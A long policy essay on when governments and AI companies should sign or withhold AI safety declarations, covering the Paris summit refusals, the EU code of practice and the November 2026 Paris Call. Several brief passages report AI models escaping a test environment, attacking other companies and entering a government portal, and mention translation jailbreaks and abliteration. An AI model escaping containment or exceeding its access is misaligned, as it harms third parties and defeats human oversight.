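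According to the Canadian announcement, the Paris Call was open to new signatories and the list would keep changing. A government loses little by waiting when a text stays open like this. It can join within days, as France seems to have done with the Call for Control, or watch for a year to see whether the first signatories publish anything. But if everyone waits, there will be no first signatories to learn from.

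Leaving a voluntary agreement is easy, but leaving a treaty takes longer. Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, but remained a party for another year. A signatory that may want to leave a declaration should state its conditions for leaving when it signs. If it leaves without having done so, people will reasonably suspect that it left because the promise became inconvenient.

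### Two refusals in Paris

In February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris summit statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused "for very different reasons", according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

A government spokesperson said Britain did not sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions about national security. The United States gave no clear reason, as NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* reported at the time. CSIS says that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. The nearest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit,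 given before the refusals became public. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said in the speech that the United States did not want to go it alone.

Britain apparently wanted the text to do more, while the United States wanted it to do less. If the French hosts had strengthened the wording on governance, they might have won over Britain but would have pushed the United States further away. Refusing to sign until the text changes is much less effective when another holdout wants the opposite changes.

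Britain's response was mixed. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, according to a letter from Twycross (2025), a British minister, to a member of the House of Lords. It had also tried to change the statement. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the technology department, told Parliament in March 2025 that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" with the French but could not reach agreement on every part. British negotiators may well have asked for specific changes, but the government's public explanation didn't include the wording they wanted. The day after the summit, a member of the Lords asked whether Britain would suggest amendments. Lord Vallance, a minister, replied two weeks later and said only that the declaration lacked practical clarity.

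The refusals don't seem to have achieved much. France published the statement without the British and American signatures. Britain took some criticism at home, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact responded with *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons thought refusing without a clear explanation might weaken any British claim to set the standard for trustworthy AI, though it suspected the decision was more a signal than a major change of policy. Downing Street also had to deny that it was following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

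Refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement seems to have done Britain and the United States little lasting harm. In November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined Emmanuel Macron's meeting on the Paris Call and offered the help of the British AI Security Institute. India had co-hosted the Paris summit and signed its statement, but it still joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration the same month. Governments that refuse one declaration can evidently expect invitations to the next, so refusal does less damage than diplomats tend to assume. That doesn't make refusal more effective, however, and although Britain gave a reason, it did not publicly tell the French what would have changed its mind.

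### Three answers to the EU code of practice

AI companies faced a similar choice in July 2025, when the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a useful case because different companies signed all of it, part of it and none of it, and more than a year has passed since. But it is regional rather than international, and it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to them whether they sign or not. It is therefore an imperfect guide to what happens when a company refuses a declaration that isn't tied to any law.

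The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. In return for signing, they may rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission will focus on whether they follow it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing. Signatories don't have to do everything at once, since the Commission will assume good faith while they put the measures in place.

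Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta could have accepted part of the code, since the Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025).

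Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU AI Act's code of practice, leaving out the other two. It must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. In a statement reproduced in LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety*, xAI said that parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation and that the copyright provisions were too broad.

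The Commission expects companies that refuse to sign the code to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the code. It also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials would know less about what they were doing.

This warning is hard to check against what happened. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it used them within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One set, on safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal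 talks with the Commission. The Commission seems to have chosen both groups for what they had built or failed to publish, rather than for whether they had signed.

Signing didn't protect companies from questions. In October 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, had received binding requests after their models attacked other companies during tests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Commission has not published a full list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta received more requests than its rivals.

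Signatories sit on a taskforce that the Commission's AI Office chairs, which gives them a hearing that other companies don't get. At its July 2026 meeting, officials explained that companies may have to study how people use a model after its release, as well as testing it beforehand. They also said that companies could rely on clauses about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* calls the taskforce an early warning system for signatories. The AI Office published a report of the meeting about two weeks later, so Meta, which hadn't signed, could read it but couldn't ask questions or argue for a different interpretation.

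Meta has continued to develop frontier models since refusing to sign the code. On 12 October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties under the AI Act depend partly on whether it publishes the model's weights, because genuinely open models are exempt from some of the documentation rules. Its refusal to sign the code doesn't affect those duties.

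The partial signature also had limits. Signing a chapter on the safety of advanced models did not help when the Commission opened an investigation into Musk's social network X in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The investigation came after sexually explicit manipulated images made with xAI's Grok appeared on X, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts.

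| Response | Company | Terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full signature | OpenAI, Anthropic and 19 others | May use the code to show compliance with the Act | A seat on the taskforce, but OpenAI and Anthropic still received binding requests |
| Partial signature | xAI | May use the code for safety and security only | Must prove compliance on transparency and copyright another way |
| Refusal | Meta | Must prove compliance another way, and may face more requests | Kept releasing models, with no seat on the taskforce |

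If a company objects to only part of a text, signing the rest seems to me better than refusing, because the sponsors then learn which parts are the problem. Sponsors of international declarations could make this possible by dividing their texts into chapters that can be signed separately. They would have to decide in advance which chapters every signatory must accept, since companies will otherwise tend to choose the ones that are easiest for them to follow.

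### When withholding a signature pays

A simple calculation can help a ministry decide whether to sign a weak draft or hold out for a better one. The numbers here are invented, only to show which considerations matter and how they interact.

Let *N* be the value of no agreement, *W* the value of the weak draft and *S* the value of the stronger text that the ministry wants. If the ministry signs the draft, it gets *W*. If it withholds its signature, one of three things happens:

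- With probability *p*, the sponsors make the change, the ministry signs and it gets *S*.
- With probability *q*, the agreement collapses and it gets *N*.
- Otherwise the others adopt the weak draft without it. The ministry still gets *W*, because other countries are keeping their promises, but it pays a cost *c* for being outside, such as losing access to shared test results.

The expected value of withholding is therefore *pS* + *qN* + (1 − *p* − *q*)(*W* − *c*). Subtracting *W*, the value of signing, shows that withholding is better if

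*p*(*S* − *W*) > *q*(*W* − *N*) + (1 − *p* − *q*)*c*

The left side is the expected gain from winning the change. The right side is the sum of the expected losses from collapse and from being left outside.

Suppose that *N* = 0, *W* = 10, *S* = 30, *c* = 3 and *q* = 0.1. If the ministry has a 20% chance of winning the change, the expected gain from withholding is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The expected losses total 3.1, with 0.1 × 10 = 1 from collapse and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from being outside, so withholding is better by 0.9. If the chance is only 10%, the gain falls to 2 and the losses rise to 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, so signing is better by 1.4. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 16%. Few ministries can tell a 10% chance from a 20% one, and those that can't shouldn't be very confident in either answer.

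Suppose that signing the weak draft also does some harm by giving it legitimacy it doesn't deserve. This harm arises only if the ministry signs the unimproved draft. With a 10% chance of winning the change, signing was ahead by 1.4, so any harm above 1.4 reverses the result. If the harm is 2, for example, signing is worth 8 and withholding is worth 8.6. A harm of 2 is small compared with the draft's value of 10, so when the decision is close, the objection about legitimising flawed processes doesn't have to be very strong to change it.

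The model leaves out a good deal, including the option of signing with a condition to be met by a set date, as the countries that wanted controls on CFCs did in effect in 1985. Suppose that doing so gives the ministry a chance *r* of getting the stronger text later. Signing is then worth 10 + 20*r* (again ignoring the legitimacy cost), which beats withholding even in the first case if *r* is above 4.5%. A government considering withholding should therefore first ask whether the sponsors would accept a deadline for the change.

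It also covers only one country. Five governments might each think they were taking a small risk by withholding their signatures, but if each independently has a 10% chance of causing the agreement to collapse, the chance that it collapses is 41%.

Reputation is missing too. A ministry that threatens to stay out and then gives in will find the next negotiation harder to win, while holding firm may make it easier. Finally, the result depends on whose interests the values include. A ministry that counts only its own country's interests may be too willing to risk a collapse that would hurt everyone else.

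### Writing a condition that works

A ministry can improve its chance of winning a change by setting a specific condition with a deadline and saying what it will do if the condition isn't met. The drafters need the power to meet the condition, and outsiders need to be able to check whether the sponsors have met it.

Britain's objection to the Paris statement can serve as an example. Turned into a condition, it would have been something like this:

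> We will sign once the declaration gives more practical clarity on global governance.

The French could have added a paragraph on governance and claimed to have met the condition, and Britain could have said that the paragraph was not clear enough. Nobody else could have judged who was right. A stronger version might have used some unfinished business from Seoul, where ministers had set out to propose thresholds for severe AI risks before the Paris summit:

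> We will sign if, by noon on 10 February, the text commits signatories to publishing proposed thresholds for severe AI risks by 30 September 2025 and names the organisation that will draft them. Otherwise, we will not sign, and we will publish the sentence we proposed.

This version is specific because the sentence it describes is either in the text or not. It sets one date for the drafters and another for the signatories. The first keeps the sponsors from delaying an answer until after the launch, when a signature is worth less to them. The second lets journalists know when to ask where the thresholds are.

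Governments can easily overlook whether the drafters have the power to meet a condition. France could have added a sentence to its own summit's statement, although other signatories might have objected. It could not have made China open its laboratories to inspectors. A government that sets a condition the drafters cannot meet is really refusing, and it would be more honest to say so. It can still ask the sponsors to try, for example by inviting a country by a certain date, because they can send the invitation whether or not the country accepts.

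The consequence of an unmet condition has to be something the supporter would actually do. A supporter can credibly threaten to withhold its signature and publish the wording it proposed, but not to leave all AI diplomacy over one paragraph. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked what the British government was doing to make companies honour the Seoul commitments. Clark replied for the government that it expected all of them to stand by their agreements, and that its AI Security Institute was discussing their safety frameworks with them. The deadline for publishing those frameworks had passed months earlier, but Clark named no consequence for a company that still hadn't published one.

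A ministry usually does better to set one or two conditions than ten. Sponsors who receive a long list can grant the three easiest items and announce that they have met most of the ministry's concerns. A ministry that wants several changes should say which of them its signature depends on.

A ministry can first raise its condition in private, because sponsors may find it easier to make a concession that nobody saw them resist. But it should tell them when it will publish the condition, preferably while they can still change the text. Otherwise, it could sign without getting what it asked for and nobody outside the negotiations would know.

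The same approach works after signing. A supporter that joins a declaration because the sponsors promised to appoint an independent reviewer could announce that it will withdraw on 1 July if they haven't appointed one by 30 June. It should say this in the statement announcing its signature.

### What differs for companies

Companies have less freedom than states to make their support conditional on what others do, because competition law limits what rivals may promise one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. Good intentions don't excuse a breach. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but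 the Court rejected public safety as a justification.

Under competition law, an agreement between developers to delay their next models could look very much like an agreement to restrict supply. Promises to publish test results or hire an outside auditor are much safer legally, because each company remains free to decide what to sell and when. The state lawmakers' letter asking companies to coordinate their pace could not protect those companies from federal competition law. Companies that want a joint slowdown would do better to ask the government to require one, because American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

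A company should address its conditions to the sponsors and decide on its own whether the sponsors have met them. It should consult its competition lawyers before it discusses the text with a rival.

Directors also have duties to shareholders, but these are a weaker excuse for refusing than executives sometimes suggest. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith. A board that thought outside testing would protect the company from lawsuits and scandals could commit to it without much legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. A company with a controlling shareholder can't plausibly blame its other shareholders for a refusal. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

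Shareholders have an interest in accurate promises. If a listed company says publicly that independent experts test all its models, and they don't, investors who lose money when this comes out may sue. This is a reason to make only promises the company can keep, and to have someone with proper authority make them. The EU code sensibly requires the person who signs the form to have the authority to bind the company.

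Companies probably worry most about losing customers to rivals who don't sign. The EU code reduces this worry because the AI Act also applies to companies that don't sign. No Chinese developer is listed as a signatory, but the Commission still sent several Chinese companies binding requests for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung. A company that intends to behave well therefore has good reason to prefer commitments backed by law.

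Where there is no law, a company can ask the agreement's sponsors to include a threshold. For example, the most expensive commitments might begin only when eight of the ten largest developers have signed. Treaties have long used thresholds, and the Framework Convention on AI has one. A threshold lets each company sign without the risk of being alone, but it can also help companies avoid the commitments, since the last few can keep them from ever starting by not signing. It should therefore cover only commitments that would put a lone signatory at a serious disadvantage, which publishing a safety framework would not.

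### What differs for states

Competition law doesn't stop governments from coordinating their conditions, but they have parliaments and allies to think about.

A minister can usually sign a declaration quickly, without a vote, but if the text requires money or a new law, parliament can refuse to provide it. A government considering a promise of mandatory tests, for instance, should first find out whether it has the votes. If it isn't sure, it can commit in an interpretive statement to introducing a bill by a certain date, which is within its power, without promising that the bill will pass.

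A difficult parliament can also be useful in negotiations. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by limiting their own freedom to give way. A minister who can show that parliament will reject any text without incident reporting makes a more believable threat than one who merely says that incident reporting is important. But if two governments commit themselves to incompatible demands, neither can back down, and the agreement fails although both might have preferred a compromise.

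Alliances affect both the consequences of refusing and how people interpret a refusal. In the calculation above, much of *c* may have nothing to do with AI. A country that depends on an ally for defence or trade may fear that refusing the ally's declaration will make other negotiations harder, and may be equally afraid to sign a text the ally has rejected. Britain said its refusal in Paris was unconnected to the American one, but many people would have assumed otherwise because the two countries refused on the same day. A government in that position should publish its reasons and proposed wording early, preferably before its ally announces a decision.

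Bargaining power depends mainly on what the sponsors would lose if a country stayed out. A country with frontier developers, chip factories or a very large market can often win a change by itself. Small countries without any of these usually can't, but they can do better by agreeing on one condition. If ten governments ask for the same change, refusing it could lose the sponsors ten signatures at the launch, whereas refusing a request made by only one government would lose them at most one. Acting together raises both the chance of winning the change and the chance that the agreement collapses. The group should therefore choose a change that the sponsors can accept without losing other signatories, such as publishing the results of tests that companies have already agreed to run.

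## The Paris Call of November 2026 put through the tests

The Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026 already includes a promise to publish test results. It is still open for signature, so any government or company that hasn't joined can use the four tests to decide whether it should.

### How France put the Call together

Emmanuel Macron launched the Call at a meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people attended in person or by video. According to ABC Color, the meeting followed up on contacts between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June.

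The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined Macron. So did the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. Seven companies sent executives, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

No EU official was on the list of participants, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) had a subheading on whether Macron was bypassing the EU. The omission was strange because the European Commission enforces the AI Act against the developers at the meeting, and its president had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier.

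France gave at least some guests short notice of the meeting. Jiji Press reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters the French government had notified Japan late in the week before the Monday meeting. That left a G7 government only a few days to prepare. The companies may have had longer, given the contacts since June, but France has not explained who drafted the text or when each participant first saw it.

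### Who signed

The Canadian and Dutch governments, both signatories, published different lists. Canada's is in the Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch list is on the government's website.

| List | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
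| Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same companies, except Sakana AI | None |

The Dutch list is wrong about Japan. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that the Japanese government held back from endorsing the document, and the Egyptian outlet El Balad reports that Kihara said Japan had decided not to sign. Global News in Canada also named Japan as an endorser, but it may have used an earlier version of the Canadian prime minister's office page, which the office revised nearly six hours after publishing it.

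The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so somebody may have copied the list of participants. That doesn't explain the companies, since nine are listed and only seven sent executives. The Dutch list isn't simply a later one either, because Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries and ten companies that evening, hours after the Dutch page appeared.

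It is unclear whether Britain and Sierra Leone signed. Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) summarises what Andy Burnham told the meeting but doesn't mention a signature, which a government would normally announce. Until either government confirms that it signed, the safest count is six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch figure of nine states is at least one too high. By early December, nobody appeared to have announced joining since the launch.

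The United States attended but didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, as BetaKit noted, and xAI is on neither list. None of them seems to have given a public reason, though Donald Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" in September makes the American reason easy to guess.

Japan did explain itself, with Kihara saying that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi used the meeting to promote the Hiroshima process, which Japan started. Japan also wants to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. It may therefore prefer to build on its own framework.

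Macron wrote after the meeting that "we secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). This was an exaggeration, since Bessent and Takaichi were both there.

### The text

The table grades the main clauses by who must act, how firm the verb is and what an outsider could check. A clause is strong if outsiders could show that a signatory had broken it, medium if the promise is real but a breach would be hard to show, and weak if a signatory could do nothing and still claim to have kept it. The wording comes from the version the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

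| Subject | Who must act | Main wording | Qualifiers and gaps | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Nobody named to draft it | Medium |
| Publishing test results | All signatories | "agree to publish" | "non-sensitive", with nobody named to decide what that means | Strong |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | "within their control", and no rule on when to use them | Medium |
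| Disclosure of capabilities and risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Doesn't specify to whom or when | Medium |
| Third-party evaluation | Developers | "support" | "where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" | Weak |
| Incident sharing | All signatories | "recognize the value of" | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Weak |
| Whistleblower channels | Policymakers | "commit to offer" | Covers "systemic risks" reported "on reasonable grounds" | Strong |

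None of these clauses has a deadline, so a signatory can delay acting on even the strong ones for a long time before anyone can fairly accuse it of breaking them.

The promise to publish test results is the most useful, because signatories also agreed to use a standard format and put the results in a shared public repository, where readers could compare companies. But the promise covers only "our evaluations" and doesn't oblige anyone to run a particular test, so a developer that tests less will have less to publish.

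The shutdown clause is better than most of its kind because it covers training and internal use as well as released models. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Both companies have signed the Call. The limit "within their control" is unavoidable, since Mistral can't switch off a downloaded copy of its model. The larger gap is that developers have promised to build a switch but not to use it in any particular situation. Five of the ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already gone further in Seoul, where they promised to stop if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds.

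The Call's two passages on outside evaluation are inconsistent. In the first, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. In the second, developers will support independent evaluators only where appropriate and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let an outsider test a model before release could argue that refusing is its existing practice. I have graded the second, weaker passage because it is specifically about developers and they are likely to cite it.

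The clause on incidents opens with all three groups "committed to information sharing", but the sentence meant to spell out that commitment only recognises the value of sharing. BetaKit reported that the companies had committed to providing early warnings, which is more than the detailed wording supports. Under this text, OpenAI would still have no clear duty to warn Australia that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal. The clause does mention "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses.

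Other press accounts also made the text sound firmer. ABC Color reported that developers would inform the public about their systems' risks and that policymakers had committed to clarifying liability for large-scale harm. In the English text, developers "disclose" without any mention of the public, and policymakers only "recognize the need" for clearer liability.

Developers also "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for editing an open model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Acknowledging the risk commits them to nothing, which is unfortunate because several signatories release or host open models and could have said what they would do about it.

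The Call narrowly passes the test of text. Two of its seven clauses are specific enough for outsiders to check, and they could check two more, on shutdown and disclosure, if developers published what they had built and disclosed. The Call is more demanding than the White House Accord on publication but less demanding than the Seoul commitments on when to stop.

### Participation

All six confirmed states are high-income countries, though Sierra Leone would be an exception if it has signed. The ministerial statement at Seoul in May 2024 had a much broader membership. *安全、革新的で包摂的なAIの発展のためのソウル閣僚声明* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda among the participants. None of these countries is on either list for Paris.

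Civil society was better represented than in most such agreements, because four organisations signed alongside the states and companies. Three work on AI safety, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, and the fourth, Ifri, is a French foreign policy institute. No signatory represents workers, consumers or people harmed by AI.

The Paris Call covers less of frontier AI than the number of companies that signed it suggests. Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so their signatures do little to control the models that could help someone attack a hospital. A better measure is how many of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September also signed in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic did, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not. No Chinese developer signed in Paris either.

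Apparently anyone can endorse the Call, but France hasn't published any terms. A country that joined next spring wouldn't know whether it could help write the evaluation framework or would have to accept what the first signatories had written.

The Call also lacks a plan for reaching the missing developers. It refers to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators whose founding members in 2024 included the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network could spread common testing methods to countries that never sign the Call. That would help with measurement, but the network has no authority over companies.

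The Call passes the fairness test because it is open and makes no rules for outsiders yet, but it fails the coverage test for now. The sponsors could improve its coverage most by bringing in the European Commission, which has legal powers over Google, Meta and xAI whether or not they sign.

### Transparency and accountability

France held the negotiations in private and published no draft. The final text is public in more than one version. In the version on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page, the signatories want quick results on "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch version also includes verification, but the Canadian one leaves it out. No commitment depends on that word, and the omission may be a copying mistake. Still, verification is one of the most disputed subjects in AI diplomacy, so it matters whether Canada signed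 a text that includes it. France could settle both this and the confusion about signatories by keeping one dated page with the official text and the names.

Transparency about performance depends on the promised repository, but nobody has announced who will run it or when it will open. If it works, the Call will be more transparent than any earlier agreement between governments and AI companies.

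The Call does much worse on accountability. Nobody has the right to demand an explanation from a signatory. The Call has no outside reviewer, no reporting schedule and no procedure for removing a company that breaks its commitments.

The Call comes closest to naming a supervisor in its passage on strict compliance, which puts developers under the oversight of "competent national authorities". This could be a serious commitment where such an authority exists. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States hasn't signed. For France, Finland and the Netherlands, the authority with power over frontier models is the European Commission, which isn't a national body and wasn't at the meeting. Canada has no AI regulator at all. Strict compliance therefore requires little of a company, because hardly any standards apply to it.

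Whistleblower channels may be the best source of accountability in the text. They add little in the three EU countries, where the law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but Canada and Bahrain would have to take new measures. The companies made no matching promise about their own contracts, although they recognised the importance of reporting lines "that protect internal researchers". An employee could therefore have a safe channel to the government and still be bound by an agreement not to criticise her employer.

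### The critics and the replies

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped launch the earlier *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, told Stanciuc's outlet that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and she adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. When the earlier campaign began, CeSIA's Charbel-Raphaël Segerie explained the group's position in Génération-NT's *IA hors de contrôle*, saying that if countries can't agree on what they want to do with AI, they must at least agree on what AI must never do.

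The Seoul commitments already require companies to set thresholds, but each company sets its own, so a model that one developer would refuse to release could be acceptable to another. The Paris Call doesn't include even a request that companies state their thresholds in the same terms, although a defender could reply that it builds on the Seoul commitments. CeSIA is right about this gap, but agreeing on common limits would have been very difficult at a meeting that Japan heard about a few days beforehand. The sponsors could realistically have asked companies to publish their existing thresholds side by side, which would at least show where they differ.

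Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement", but that without teeth and without regulators to follow up "it will never work". This is mostly a criticism of governments, because only Canada can create a Canadian regulator. But it also applies to the Call, whose strictest clause depends on national authorities that several signatories don't have.

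His worry applies more strongly in Canada for another reason. The federal government recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the signatories. Ottawa will own part of a company it is supposed to supervise, which gives it a financial reason to be lenient. The government has also used a voluntary agreement with AI companies to respond to complaints about data centres. If ministers start citing the Paris Call as a reason not to legislate, signing it will have done harm in Canada.

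Supporters can also point out that the Call remains open to new signatories, and that existing bodies can do much of the technical work, so France doesn't need to create an agency first. These are reasons to expect progress on testing methods at little expense. They don't help much with enforcement, since none of the bodies the Call mentions supervises companies.

Britain may provide the timetable that the Call lacks. On 30 November, Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would rest on four guardrails:

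- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three overlap heavily with the Paris Call. Britain's AI Security Institute will also publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the dates of the Manchester summit as 27–28 November 2027. So there is now a deadline and an organisation doing the preparatory work. The countries that wanted limits on CFCs secured both at Vienna in 1985.

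The G20 includes the United States and China, so it would solve the problem of coverage if they agreed, but they may well not. Jiji Press reported that G20 innovation ministers declared in September 2026 that new AI rules should only fill gaps in existing ones. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that Burnham himself accepted that the world couldn't wait for the summit. Nothing in the Paris Call connects it to Manchester, so its signatories would have to decide to take its promises there.

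### A decision for a middle-income state

Kenya, for example, signed the Call for Control in September and belongs to the network of government evaluators, but it isn't on either list for Paris.

The strongest reason for Kenya to sign is that the evaluation framework doesn't exist yet. Whoever writes it will choose which dangers to test for and in which languages. These choices will be hard to reverse, and they matter to Kenyans. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Signing would also require little work. Kenya would have to set up a whistleblower channel and publish the results of any evaluations it ran, and it would probably run few for now.

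The strongest reason for Kenya to wait is that it gets most of the benefits without signing. The repository is supposed to be public, so a Kenyan ministry could read it either way. Signing would not give Kenya a right to be warned if a model damaged its hospitals or banks, or a guaranteed part in writing the framework, while France could present the Call as a global agreement. Kenya can also work on these questions elsewhere, including in the UN dialogue and the group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. Japan's foreign ministry puts that group at about 70 countries and regions, many more than have signed in Paris.

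Kenya should wait for a short time and make its signature conditional. The Call already exists, so holding back can't cause it to collapse, and the cost of staying outside is small. Kenya also has more bargaining power than usual, because the sponsors have no confirmed signatory from outside the high-income countries. It will lose that advantage once it signs or another middle-income country does. It could ask for three things by 28 February 2027:

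1. France asks each company whether it will warn the government of any country that an incident has damaged, within 72 hours of discovering it, and publishes the answers.
2. France names the people who will draft the evaluation framework, including at least one expert from an African institution.
3. The drafters publish a plan for testing models in widely spoken African languages.

France can do the first two by itself, and the drafters could do the third. Kenya should sign only if France does the first two. If France refuses, Kenya should publish its request and stay outside. It can credibly threaten to do this because it would lose so little. It would also do well to invite Ghana, Rwanda and others to make the same request.

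### A decision for a frontier developer

Google signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code of practice and the White House Accord, but not the Paris Call. The strongest argument for signing is that Google has already made most of the Call's promises elsewhere. It would have to do little more, and the Call would gain one of the most important developers it lacks. Google would also have more influence over the evaluation framework. If OpenAI and Anthropic help to write it and governments later turn it into law, Google may have to follow a procedure designed around its competitors' models.

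The best argument for waiting is that the promise of strict compliance covers any standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, without specifying which countries' authorities count. Google may therefore be promising to follow standards that a country such as Bahrain hasn't written yet. If Google broke such a promise after advertising it to customers, it might face a complaint of deception in the United States. The proposed British standards are also due soon, so by waiting a few weeks Google could see what strict compliance might involve. Meta and xAI have promised nothing in Paris and could spend elsewhere the money that Google would spend on its commitments.

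I think Google should sign now and publish its reading of the unclear clauses. Google's problem, unlike Kenya's, is mostly ambiguity, which it can reduce without anyone's permission. It could state that it will follow the standards of authorities with legal power over its models in the countries where it offers them. To show that it isn't using the statement to weaken the Call, it should also read one clause more strictly than it has to, for example by promising to publicly disclose known risks the day it releases a model. The extra costs are mainly for testing and publishing, and a company of Google's size can bear them even if Meta doesn't.

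Google should attach two conditions, addressed to France rather than to its rivals so as to avoid trouble with competition law:

1. By 30 June 2027, France names the organisation that will run the repository and publishes the standard format for test results.
2. By the same date, each signatory state names an office that can receive confidential reports of incidents.

Google could promise to publish its own results on 1 July in a format other companies could copy, and to name the states that still had no office to receive reports. It can do both whatever France decides, and its results would be public even if nobody had built the repository. Threatening to withdraw if France missed the deadline would look like an excuse for leaving.
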